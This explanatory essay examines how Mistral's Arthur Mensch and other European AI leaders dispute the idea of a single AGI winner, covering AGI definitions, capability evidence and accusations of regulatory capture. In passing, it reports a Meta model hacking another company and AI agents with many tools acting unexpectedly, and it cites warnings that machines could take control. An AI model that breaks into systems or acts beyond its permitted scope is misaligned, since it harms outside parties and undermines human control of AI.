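# European AI leaders' case against a single winner of the AGI race

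## What is the winner-take-all account of AGI, and who in Europe disputes it?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Many people in the American AI industry expect it within a few years or think it has already arrived, and some of them believe that whoever builds it first will gain most of the resulting wealth and power. The best-known critic of that belief in Europe is Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that makes the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The heads of several other European developers have also disputed parts of it.

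Large investments and policy decisions depend on who is right. If there can be only one winner, a company in fifth place is wasting its investors' money, and Europe must either join an enormously expensive race or buy its AI from the winner. If several developers can keep pace with one another, a smaller company can be profitable and a government can choose among suppliers.

### The terms

People in the field disagree on what counts as AGI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote instead of AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). That looks like a higher bar, since a system could do most paid work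 well and still do worse than many people at many things. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, is a higher bar still. A forecast about one of these may not apply to the others, yet executives switch between them, sometimes within one interview.

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. It stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, so a model can lose that status when more capable ones are released.

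An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that other people can download it and run it on their own machines under the developer's licence. *Mistral* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a short profile in Time, uses the looser and more common phrase "open source" for models that anyone can download, modify and run. That phrase can mislead, because many developers who release weights keep their training data private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed partner's. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) covers an October 2026 essay in which Mensch complains that the owner of a closed model sets the price, decides which uses to allow and chooses which versions stay available.

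Developers also need compute, the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, ranks access to chips as the most important ingredient of AI development, ahead of talent and data. Compute is also the most expensive ingredient. In early 2025, Amodei estimated that AI of the kind he described would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

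### The four steps

The winner-take-all account is a chain of four claims:

1. AGI is attainable soon.
2. The first to build it keeps or widens its lead.
3. That lead brings most of the value or power.
4. Being first therefore outweighs other aims.

This account is a reconstruction. American executives have stated parts of the argument at different times, mostly with reservations, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one of them.

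Amodei's essay comes fairly close to the first three steps. He wrote it to argue for tighter American controls on chip exports to China, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released cheap models that came near the American ones on some tasks. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get enough chips by then, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help make even smarter AI systems. The United States and its allies might then hold a commanding position in the world for a long time.

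Most of the argument about a single winner depends on the second step, and Anthropic gave a version of the mechanism behind it in May 2026. A developer with more compute can run more experiments, which lead to more improvements in how models are trained, and those improvements let the developer get more out of each chip. As models take over more of the research, they help to build their own successors, which strengthens the feedback loop. On this reasoning, an advantage in chips grows into an advantage in methods, and then into a lasting lead in AI.

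But Amodei was talking about countries. In the same essay he assumed that several American companies would have the millions of chips they needed, so his "unipolar world" leaves room for fierce competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One can accept everything he says about America and China and still doubt that any one company will come out on top. He also called it unclear whether the lead would last, and claimed only "at least the possibility" that it might. Anthropic's later paper is similarly cautious. In it, the company objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and the advantage it describes is a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories. Two years is a long time in AI, but such a lead would still have to be defended.

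The argument over whether AGI is near had shifted by the autumn of 2026. Curi and colleagues reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company's leaders and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke openly of AGI arriving. Five days later, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Anyone who denies that AGI is near now has to say what it would require that these systems lack.

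The clearest example of the fourth step from a company head involves sacrificing money, not safety. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told an interviewer in September 2025 that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He reasoned that if superintelligence turns out to be possible in three years and a company has planned for five, it will be out of position for the most important technology in history (Fortune, 2025). This argument does not quite require a single winner, because being late could be ruinous even in a market with five survivors. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the full version in September 2026, when he said that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

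Other American statements oppose concentrated control of AGI, and some come from the same people. In an April 2026 blog post quoted by PC Gamer, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed the "totalizing philosophy" of "being the one to control AGI" for making people "do crazy things". His complaint is evidence that the Europeans did not invent the attitude they attack. The same month, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, described two possible futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which power is decentralised among people, and called the second much better. Zuckerberg argued similarly in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that treats a balance of power as the foundation of safety. It appeared in August 2026, days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word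 essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

OpenAI has gone somewhat further than endorsing shared power in words, which is easy for a company that is ahead to do. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and asked all the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be or who would check it. They want shared rules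 so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind, which suggests that they still find the fourth step somewhat persuasive even as they argue against it.

A person who dislikes the conclusion may be rejecting only one of the steps, and it matters a lot which one. Suppose a railway company is considering a station outside a small town. An innkeeper believes that the station is coming soon, that the first hotel beside it will stay ahead of any later one, and that the leading hotel will take most of what travellers spend. The innkeeper concludes that it is worth borrowing as much as possible, and leaving out the fire escapes, to open first.

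Skeptics respond to the winner-take-all account of AGI in four ways. Some think AGI is a fantasy. Others expect it, but think competitors could quickly match the first company to build it. A third group agrees that the first company will always have the best model, but expects the profits to go to application developers, the companies that build products on other firms' models. A fourth group accepts that AGI is coming and that one company will keep both the lead and the profits, but still wants safety measures.

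All four would vote against the innkeeper's plan, but they would agree on little else. The neighbour who expects a second hotel may well build it. Likewise, a European who rejects the idea of a single winner can still want AGI.

### Mistral and the other Europeans

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google's London-based laboratory, DeepMind. Lample, the chief science officer, and Lacroix, the chief technology officer, came from Meta. Mensch and Lample were in the same class at École Polytechnique, an elite French engineering school, which celebrated the connection in *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). Mistral says its founders saw the big technology companies closing off their research in 2022 and wanted a European company that would keep the most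 advanced AI open.

The company also had political connections from the beginning. Cédric O, a former minister under President Emmanuel Macron, was among its early advisers and shareholders. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, a health-insurance entrepreneur who helped set it up, had first proposed a non-profit backed by the French state.

Openness is both a principle and a business for Mistral, which releases open-weight models and earns money by helping companies and governments adapt them and run them on their own equipment. This appeals to customers who do not want sensitive data to leave their premises. Ostrovsky put its annualised revenue at $400 million in early 2026, about twenty times the figure a year before, and mentioned an agreement with France's armed forces ministry to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure. Mistral now describes its product as "sovereign" AI, roughly meaning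 AI that a customer can keep using without a foreign supplier's permission. Mensch therefore has a commercial interest in arguing for many open models under local control, as American executives do in saying that only the very best model matters, but these interests do not settle who is right.

Investors valued Mistral at €5.8 billion in 2024 and at €11.7 billion in September 2025, when ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, led a funding round. In September 2026 the company raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics. In its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral describes this as the largest equity round a European technology company has ever completed. A fair amount of the money is American. Nvidia and several Californian venture capital firms took part, and Microsoft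 is also a shareholder.

All this is small by American standards. Euronews (2026), reporting on the same round, put Mistral's valuation far below those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and its spending on data centres at €4 billion. The sum Zuckerberg was prepared to misspend is several times Mistral's valuation.

Mistral dominates the European side of this dispute partly because Mensch speaks publicly so often and partly because so few other European contenders remain. Bloomberg's reporters, in an article that Fortune carried in January 2025, wrote that a year earlier Europe had had several start-ups that were plausible competitors to OpenAI and Google, and that "now it has Mistral". Well-funded companies in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models. Samuelian-Werve, by then on Mistral's board, said it was "even more alone in Europe than it was before". A board member has an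 interest in presenting the company as Europe's last hope, but the reporters also wrote that many people saw Mistral's models as an also-ran next to Meta's open ones.

The thinning affects how much weight "the European view" can bear. Much of it is the view of one company, and the people who might have offered a second opinion from inside a large model-building laboratory had mostly left that business. The other developers who come into the story stand in rather different places:

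- DeepL, a German translation company under Jarek Kutylowski, trains its own specialised models and wants Europe to keep doing so.
- Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, made its name with German-built language models and in 2024 turned towards software that helps clients to use models from any maker.
- Hugging Face, which three Frenchmen founded and which has its headquarters in New York, runs the main website where developers share open-weight models.
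- Legora, a Swedish application developer, makes software for lawyers, and its chief executive thinks that Europe has more to gain from using frontier models than from building them.

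## Is AGI a religious idea, as Mistral's chief executive said?

Arthur Mensch made his best-known objection to AGI in an April 2024 interview with The New York Times. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said, and as "a strong atheist" he did not believe in AGI. *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024), Fortune's report on the interview, also quotes him calling the industry's fascination with superhuman AI "very religious".

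People who repeat Mensch's line about God often leave out his forecast in the same interview that AI would change how people do their jobs faster than earlier technological revolutions had, "not in 10 years but more like in two". He thought workers would urgently need to retrain, so he clearly did not think AI was a fad. The forecast was about half right. In June 2026, a little over two years later, he said in CNBC's *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026) that coding was the use that worked and drove demand, and that AI still had to reach manufacturing to affect the real economy.

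The atheist label stuck anyway. Fortune ran Hogg's article again in February 2025 as *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, which can make the remark look newer than it is. A September 2026 profile in the Spanish newspaper La Voz de Galicia, *Arthur Mensch, el ateo de la IA* ("the atheist of AI"), still used the label (Sampedro, 2026).

The remark is a weak argument because it works only if an AGI would be a god. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most paid work, which it could do without being eternal or all-knowing. Atheism may even make AGI easier to believe in. The British mathematician Alan Turing began his list of objections to thinking machines, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), with the theological claim that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God gives to people and not to machines. Most atheists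 reject that claim and hold that the brain, a physical object, does all of a person's thinking. If so, it is hard to see why no other physical object could ever think.

But this was a quip to a newspaper, and it is probably unfair to judge it as a formal argument. Mensch may have meant any of three more serious claims: that people believe in AGI for religious reasons, that AGI is too vague to aim at, or that AGI is impossible. His later interviews give some idea of which he meant.

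### What Mensch said later

In May 2024, a month after the interview, he told the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI was a way to increase productivity and creativity, and that it typically produced interesting content only if someone prompted it well or built a clever enough application.

He discussed AGI again on 14 January 2026, in Big Technology Podcast's *Who Wins if AI Models Commoditize?* According to the consultancy Global Advisors, which quoted the episode, he described AGI as largely a north star and doubted that one abstraction could solve every business's problems. He said some specialisation is necessary because "you don't have any human able to solve every task in the world."

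This is a good objection to a very demanding idea of AGI. It is weaker against OpenAI's definition, which covers most work rather than every task. Surgeons and airline pilots are specialists, but they start with the same kind of general-purpose brain. A model could also start out general and then be trained to specialize. Mensch presumably agrees, since Mistral earns much of its money by adapting general models to its clients' needs.

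Five days after the podcast, he told an audience at École Polytechnique that nobody yet knew how to make AI that understands people, copes with the physical world or grasps how materials behave. He presented these problems as opportunities for young engineers, which suggests he did not think them impossible to solve.

In a CNBC interview in June 2026, Mistral's chief executive played down the idea of AGI, but guessed that spending on AI might grow to about a tenth of the world's wages, or some $5 trillion, within roughly five years. He evidently thought AI could transform the economy without anyone settling whether it was AGI.

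His clearest statement, which seems to date from the autumn of 2026, appears in *Arthur Mensch*, a page of quotations from his interviews on the website CEOInterviews.AI. He said that AI systems can be "more intelligent than humans in many domains, including in research", and that there is a path to speeding up any kind of research with them. In the same answer he said that he "certainly" did not believe in the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what follows. According to the site's summary, he rejects the idea because it assumes no friction. He had already named some likely sources of friction in June, when he told CNBC that there were not enough chips or memory to meet demand, and not enough electricity in the United States.

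On 8 October 2026, Mensch discussed Mistral's new model, Large 4, on the radio station France Inter. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) quotes him promising that Mistral would become much better at mathematics in the coming months, while he played down apocalyptic risks. Rakt (2026), in *Adieu ChatGPT et Claude*, adds that he expected Mistral's AI to match OpenAI's mathematical results soon. He would be unlikely to set such a target for a capability he considered a superstition. His co-founder Guillaume Lample went further in 2026, saying that AGI was near.

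The evidence best fits the reading that Mensch has expected powerful AI since at least 2024 and objects to the idea of one all-powerful system that arrives at a particular moment and settles everything. His choice of the word "rhetoric" supports this reading, though it is also flattering because it makes him consistent. He may instead have raised his expectations as the models improved, as many people did, and it is hard to tell from the outside which explanation is right.

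### Do people believe in AGI for religious reasons?

Scholars of religion made the comparison long before Mensch did. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared popular books by roboticists and futurists, such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both groups of writers felt alienated from the world and expected a far better one to replace it suddenly, where they would live in new and perfected bodies. Early Christians expected this to happen through resurrection, while Moravec and Kurzweil hoped to copy a person's mind into a machine.

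The ancient authors trusted God to bring about the happy ending, while the modern ones trust evolution, which they expect to continue from living things into computers. Geraci also argued that such promises help researchers win attention and funding. He described a kind of writing and did not test whether its forecasts are accurate.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a more historical argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), published in the journal First Monday in the same month as Mensch's interview. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them back to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society.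 They also link the movements to people who founded and funded the leading AI laboratories. In their view, this inheritance explains why so many in the industry treat AGI as an obvious goal. AGI is supposed to bring about a utopia in which enhanced humans, or their digital descendants, spread through space.

That is a claim about who influenced and paid whom, so historians can check it, and the personal and financial links are fairly well documented. The evidence is weaker that these people expect AGI because of the ideas they held. The seven movements also disagree a good deal. Many effective altruists are among those who most want to slow AI down, which would be surprising if they all looked forward to it as salvation.

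Some company heads use language that invites the comparison with religion. In a conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Sam Altman has said that we are already in it. Andreas Dengel of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence criticises such talk as hype in an opinion piece, *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Dario Amodei said that AI would help to cure cancer and understand the universe, and then warned of immense and grave risks. He paired paradise with catastrophe, much as Geraci's sources do. But someone who uses the language of salvation can still have ordinary reasons for a forecast, and Amodei's essay on export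 controls is mostly about chips.

One sign that the belief itself is religious would be forecasts that ignore evidence, so that the date keeps slipping while confidence stays the same. Another would be belief that depends more on belonging to a community than on knowing the technology. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan made roughly this second charge in an interview with the French newspaper Libération in October 2026. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he describes young employees of AI companies who have never built real products and who meet to discuss grand science-fiction ideas, a little like the regulars of Parisian cafés in the 1920s. Jordan knows the field very well, but this is one man's impression of his younger colleagues. The charge would be weaker if people outside those circles came to expect AGI after looking at test results, or if believers moved their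 dates in both directions as results came in.

Even if everyone who believes in AGI had religious motives, the belief could still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it resembled a creation story, but in the 1960s radio astronomers found the leftover radiation that physicists had predicted from it.

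Motives matter in a more limited way. If an executive expects AGI because he hopes to live for ever or is raising money, or doubts it because he sells something else, his opinion gives nobody else a reason to agree. It makes sense to discount what all of them say, Mensch included, and to look at what the systems can do.

### Is AGI too vague to aim at?

This complaint has held up better. Jordan told Libération that "AI" had not been enough for its promoters, so they had moved on to AGI and then to superintelligence. He called superintelligence a science-fiction term that does harm when it dominates public debate, though he would not call it absurd. Yann LeCun, the French researcher and former chief AI scientist at Meta, objects to the concept of AGI itself.

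Gebru and Torres turn the complaint into a practical argument about safety. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so nobody can show that it is safe. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical device because they know what it is for. Gebru and Torres would therefore rather see researchers build systems for defined tasks.

Definitions of AGI vary a lot. Hogg described it in 2024 as AI that performs tasks as well as humans or better. The host of the World Economic Forum's podcast called it AI smarter than humans at just about everything, which others would call superintelligence. If well-informed people can study the same system and results and still disagree about whether it is AGI, the term's vagueness matters.

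Some definitions set conditions that a system can plainly fail, which counts against the view that AGI is a religious idea. *Superintelligence* (Vallotton, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence department, defines superintelligence as intelligence that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all domains. A system fails that definition if people remain better in even one domain. OpenAI's definition is also testable in principle, by giving people and machines the same list of paid jobs and counting how many the machines do better.

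A word can be vague and still refer to something real. Nobody can pinpoint the day a child becomes fluent in French, but any French speaker can tell a fluent adult from a beginner. The vagueness of "AGI" is therefore weak evidence about whether AGI is possible or near.

The lack of an agreed definition of AGI causes more trouble for the idea of a race. If nobody can say when AGI arrives, it is hard to say who got there first, and the winner by one definition may come third by another. A defender of the winner-take-all account can reply that no finish line is necessary, because Amodei's mechanism requires only that AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research and that one side gets a head start. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim from one about a prize for reaching AGI first to a forecast of how fast the leader and its rivals will each improve.

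### Is AGI impossible?

This claim would gain support if models kept scoring close to zero on some ordinary kind of work however much compute developers added, or if their gains never spread beyond the tasks developers had trained them on. Rapid gains across varied and unfamiliar work would count against it.

In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it. There was no existing proof for a model to copy from its training data, so it is no longer plausible that these systems can only rearrange what people already know. The proof shows great ability, but it is weaker evidence of generality, because mathematics is a single and unusually tidy subject.

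The Remote Labor Index is better evidence of breadth. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

Those figures challenge both enthusiasts and doubters. In April 2024, the week of Mensch's interview, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Judged by freelance work, he was badly wrong. In October 2025 Mensch would have seemed the better judge, but a year later the score was more than sixteen times as high.

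A score of 41.3% still falls short of AGI as OpenAI defines it, because it is less than half, measures matching people rather than outperforming them, and covers only work that a freelancer can do at a computer. Much paid work has to be done by hand or depends on years of knowing the same colleagues. Someone who thinks AGI impossible can still point to the gaps that Mensch listed in January, such as understanding people and the physical world, which neither of these results tests directly. But while it was reasonable in 2024 to ask believers for evidence that general capability was on its way, doubters now have to explain what will stop AI from progressing from two projects in five to most of them.

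All this strengthens the first step of the winner-take-all account, that AGI is attainable soon, but barely affects the second. A test score shows what one system could do at one time, not how long a competitor will need to match it or whether the leader will have moved further ahead by then. In Anthropic's own comparison, its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, and the newer Fable 5.2 scored roughly twice that. The gap could mean that a leader is pulling away, or it could just be the usual jump when a company releases a new model.

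The index does not measure who gets paid, either. A client who wants a finished design may not care which model produced it, and could well choose the cheapest model that is good enough. The results are also compatible with several companies reaching AGI within months of one another. On France Inter, Mensch made roughly that prediction about mathematics.

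## Do warnings about powerful AI serve American companies' lobbying?

In 2026 Mensch shifted his focus from American executives' beliefs to their interests. He said in three interviews that their warnings about powerful AI serve their companies. He made a different accusation in each interview, though people tend to treat the three as the same.

### Three accusations

Mensch made the first accusation on 20 February 2026, at an international AI summit in New Delhi. Altman had just proposed an international body to coordinate AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In January, Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on dangers such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. When Le Monde and France Inter asked Mensch about such warnings, he called them "mostly distraction tactics" and said that the extreme risks were "still science fiction". He said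 the real danger in the near future was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and that the people talking about catastrophe owned the tools for this.

The worry about influence is reasonable, because a company whose chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people could tilt an election without many of them noticing. But it doesn't rebut Amodei, whose essay covers the same danger. He wrote that AI companies could use their products to brainwash their users and that the public should be alert to this, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to distract people from it.

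Mensch made the second accusation on 10 June, in franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). He spoke of a "marketing of fear" that served to "solidify monopolies". OpenAI and Anthropic wanted governments to regulate AI, in his view simply to stop competitors from catching up.

On 29 September he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He was talking about AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. He said that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, so companies need ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, adds that the remarks came a day after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards.

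Mensch can consistently call human extinction fiction and an agent's break-in to a computer negligence, because the two are very different. His claims that companies want to distract lawmakers and that they want to solidify a monopoly are harder to reconcile. A company with the first aim presumably wants no rules on what it does now, while a company with the second wants rules that its rivals cannot afford. A company could pursue both aims by asking for strict rules on distant dangers and none on present ones, but confirming that requires looking at what it asked for.

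Other Europeans joined in during September, after Amodei urged AI laboratories to slow the improvement of their models. On 15 September, the news agency AFP reported in *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026) a statement from Mistral that some companies were using the moment to strengthen their market position by promoting regulations designed to favour them over their competitors. Three days later, Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, that Mistral was not alone in making this charge. A Chinese summary of their story, IT之家's *美国AI巨头提议开发减速，欧洲同行和政界并不认同* (2026), names several of the others, including Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy-software company Proton, who called the proposal entirely self-serving, and the French finance minister,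 Roland Lescure, who said he could see the self-interest in asking everyone behind the leaders to slow down so that the leaders could stay first.

None of these remarks by Mensch and other European company heads contains the word "lobbying", though Mistral's statement to AFP describes the practice without naming it. Yann LeCun did use the word in October 2023, when he wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying". LeCun has since founded an AI company in Paris, but at the time he worked for Meta, an American competitor of all three men's companies.

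These are all attacks on safety warnings, which are separate from the belief that one company will win the race to AGI. Someone can think AI is extremely dangerous and still expect a dozen companies to build it. The accusation also fits poorly with the winner-take-all account, because if the first company to build AGI will pull away from everyone else, it hardly needs a law to hold its rivals back. Mensch's story makes sense only if the rivals could otherwise catch up, and he told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large". But if he is right about the lobbying, legislation could leave a few companies in control of AI even if the technology gave none of them a lasting advantage.

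### From a warning to a monopoly

Economists call the general worry regulatory capture, which means that established companies shape the rules so that the rules protect them from competitors. George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries often seek out regulation because it keeps newcomers away. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

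1. Warnings of catastrophe lead governments to make rules.
2. Rules cost newcomers more than they cost established companies.
3. Established companies therefore gain from the warnings.
4. They therefore issue the warnings in order to gain.

The first step is plausible, though governments have been slow to take it. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, and in October 2026 the main American bill on the subject was still before Congress.

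The second step often holds because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a law required every developer to spend €10 million a year on tests and paperwork, a company with sales of €50 billion would spend 0.02% of its revenue on compliance, while one with sales of €100 million would spend 10%.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, provides some evidence from a neighbouring industry. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside firms that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect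 had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

Lawmakers can weaken the second step by exempting small companies, but then the cost falls on the leading companies, and the third step may fail as well. Exemptions also create a problem because a growing company eventually reaches the threshold. Ben Brooks, who runs public policy at the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, warned in September that artificial thresholds between big laboratories and newcomers would harm open innovation at or near the frontier, according to IT之家.

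The fourth step does not follow from the other three. Google gained from the privacy law, at least for a while, but nobody thinks the European Parliament passed it to please Google. If someone benefits from something, that is a reason to look into their motives, but it does not prove what those motives are.

Selfish motives for a warning would not make it false, just as religious motives for believing in AGI would not make that belief false. For years the cigarette maker Philip Morris supported a law to let the US Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, which Congress passed in 2009. Smaller rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would make it hard for any other brand to overtake Marlboro. Anti-smoking groups campaigned for the same law. The rivals may well have been right about Philip Morris's motives, but those motives don't change the fact that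 cigarettes cause lung cancer.

The best evidence for the fourth step would be internal documents showing that executives planned to use fear against competitors, or that they privately doubted dangers they described in public. Weaker evidence would be a company asking for rules that bind its rivals but not itself, or losing interest in safety whenever a proposed rule would cost it money. Support for rules that fall mainly on the largest developers would count against the accusation, as would warnings that the same people gave before they had a company to protect.

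### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

The strongest evidence for Mensch's charge against OpenAI is Altman's proposal to the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency license the development of AI above some level of capability. Licensing is a well-known way to keep newcomers out of a market. Altman did say that the rules should not burden smaller companies and open-source projects, but such a system could easily have become stricter.

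Most of OpenAI's other lobbying has instead sought weaker regulation. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had privately pressed European officials in 2022 to soften the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and had argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have spared nearly every newcomer, so a company trying to use safety law as a barrier might have wanted to extend it to smaller rivals. OpenAI argued instead that such rules would slow innovation and should be left to the federal government.

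By May 2025 Altman had largely abandoned the licence too. At another Senate hearing, he agreed that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. Later that year Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state rules on AI. He gave his own money, but this does not look like a campaign for heavy regulation. On the whole, OpenAI's record suggests that it talked about strong rules while they were distant, then resisted them as they got closer. This behaviour is self-interested, but not in the way Mensch described in June.

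Anthropic has asked for rules more consistently. It too wanted a weaker SB 1047 at first, with no new regulator and fewer penalties before harm had occurred, but later wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a Californian law requiring frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which would have excluded Mistral, whose annualised revenue was $400 million in early 2026. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. OpenAI's president has funded the opposing side of the argument over regulation.

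Anthropic's policies coincide most plainly with its commercial interests on chip exports. Controls on sales to China hinder Chinese developers and do Anthropic little harm. But they don't stop Mistral from buying chips, and Mensch's complaint is about rules that hold back companies like his own.

The bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress is a more recent test. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already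 in Congress.

A light law would not burden competitors with much paperwork, so the draft counts against the idea that Anthropic wants the strictest rules it can get. The draft fits fairly well with a more common form of lobbying, in which a company that expects regulation helps write a mild national law to avoid fifty harsher state laws. Anthropic might also have believed that a stronger bill would not pass.

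Amodei's proposals in September 2026 give critics stronger grounds for this accusation. According to IT之家, Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called them "regulatory capture". He objected that a few large companies would decide for themselves what counts as dangerous, choose their own inspectors and then ask for an exemption from competition law. On 15 September, as AFP reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced they were working on a body to oversee AI risks, which did little to calm such fears.

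Kersting is right that inspections are not worth much when companies choose their own inspectors. The exemption from competition law is more ambiguous, because that law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, whatever their reasons. Companies would therefore need permission to slow down together whether they were sincere or forming a cartel. The details of the agreement would help to show which it was. A cartel would want limits that stop other companies just below its members' level, and inspectors who answer to those members. A sincere agreement would have to restrain the leading companies first and let outsiders check that it did.

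Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told Reuters that this was a time to speed up, but he still supported Amodei's suggestion of placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

The remaining charge is that the warnings are "marketing of fear", since a company that calls its product powerful enough to threaten humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidential papers for stock-market listings, each hoping for a valuation near $1 trillion, and some people in the industry accused them of seeking publicity. OpenAI then postponed its listing over concerns about AI safety. Delaying a listing and cancelling a model would be expensive ways to get publicity. But either decision may have had other causes, with safety given as the more appealing explanation, and outsiders have only the company's word for its reasons.

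### People with less to gain

Companies did not invent the warnings about powerful AI, which are much older than the industry. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably outstrip people before long and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

The best-known living example is Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and in December 2024 he told the BBC that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. He was an early investor in Cohere, a Canadian developer much smaller than OpenAI, but rules that crushed small developers would presumably hurt that investment. His complaint about the big companies' lobbying is the opposite of Mensch's. He told the American broadcaster CBS in April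 2025 that they were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any to begin with.

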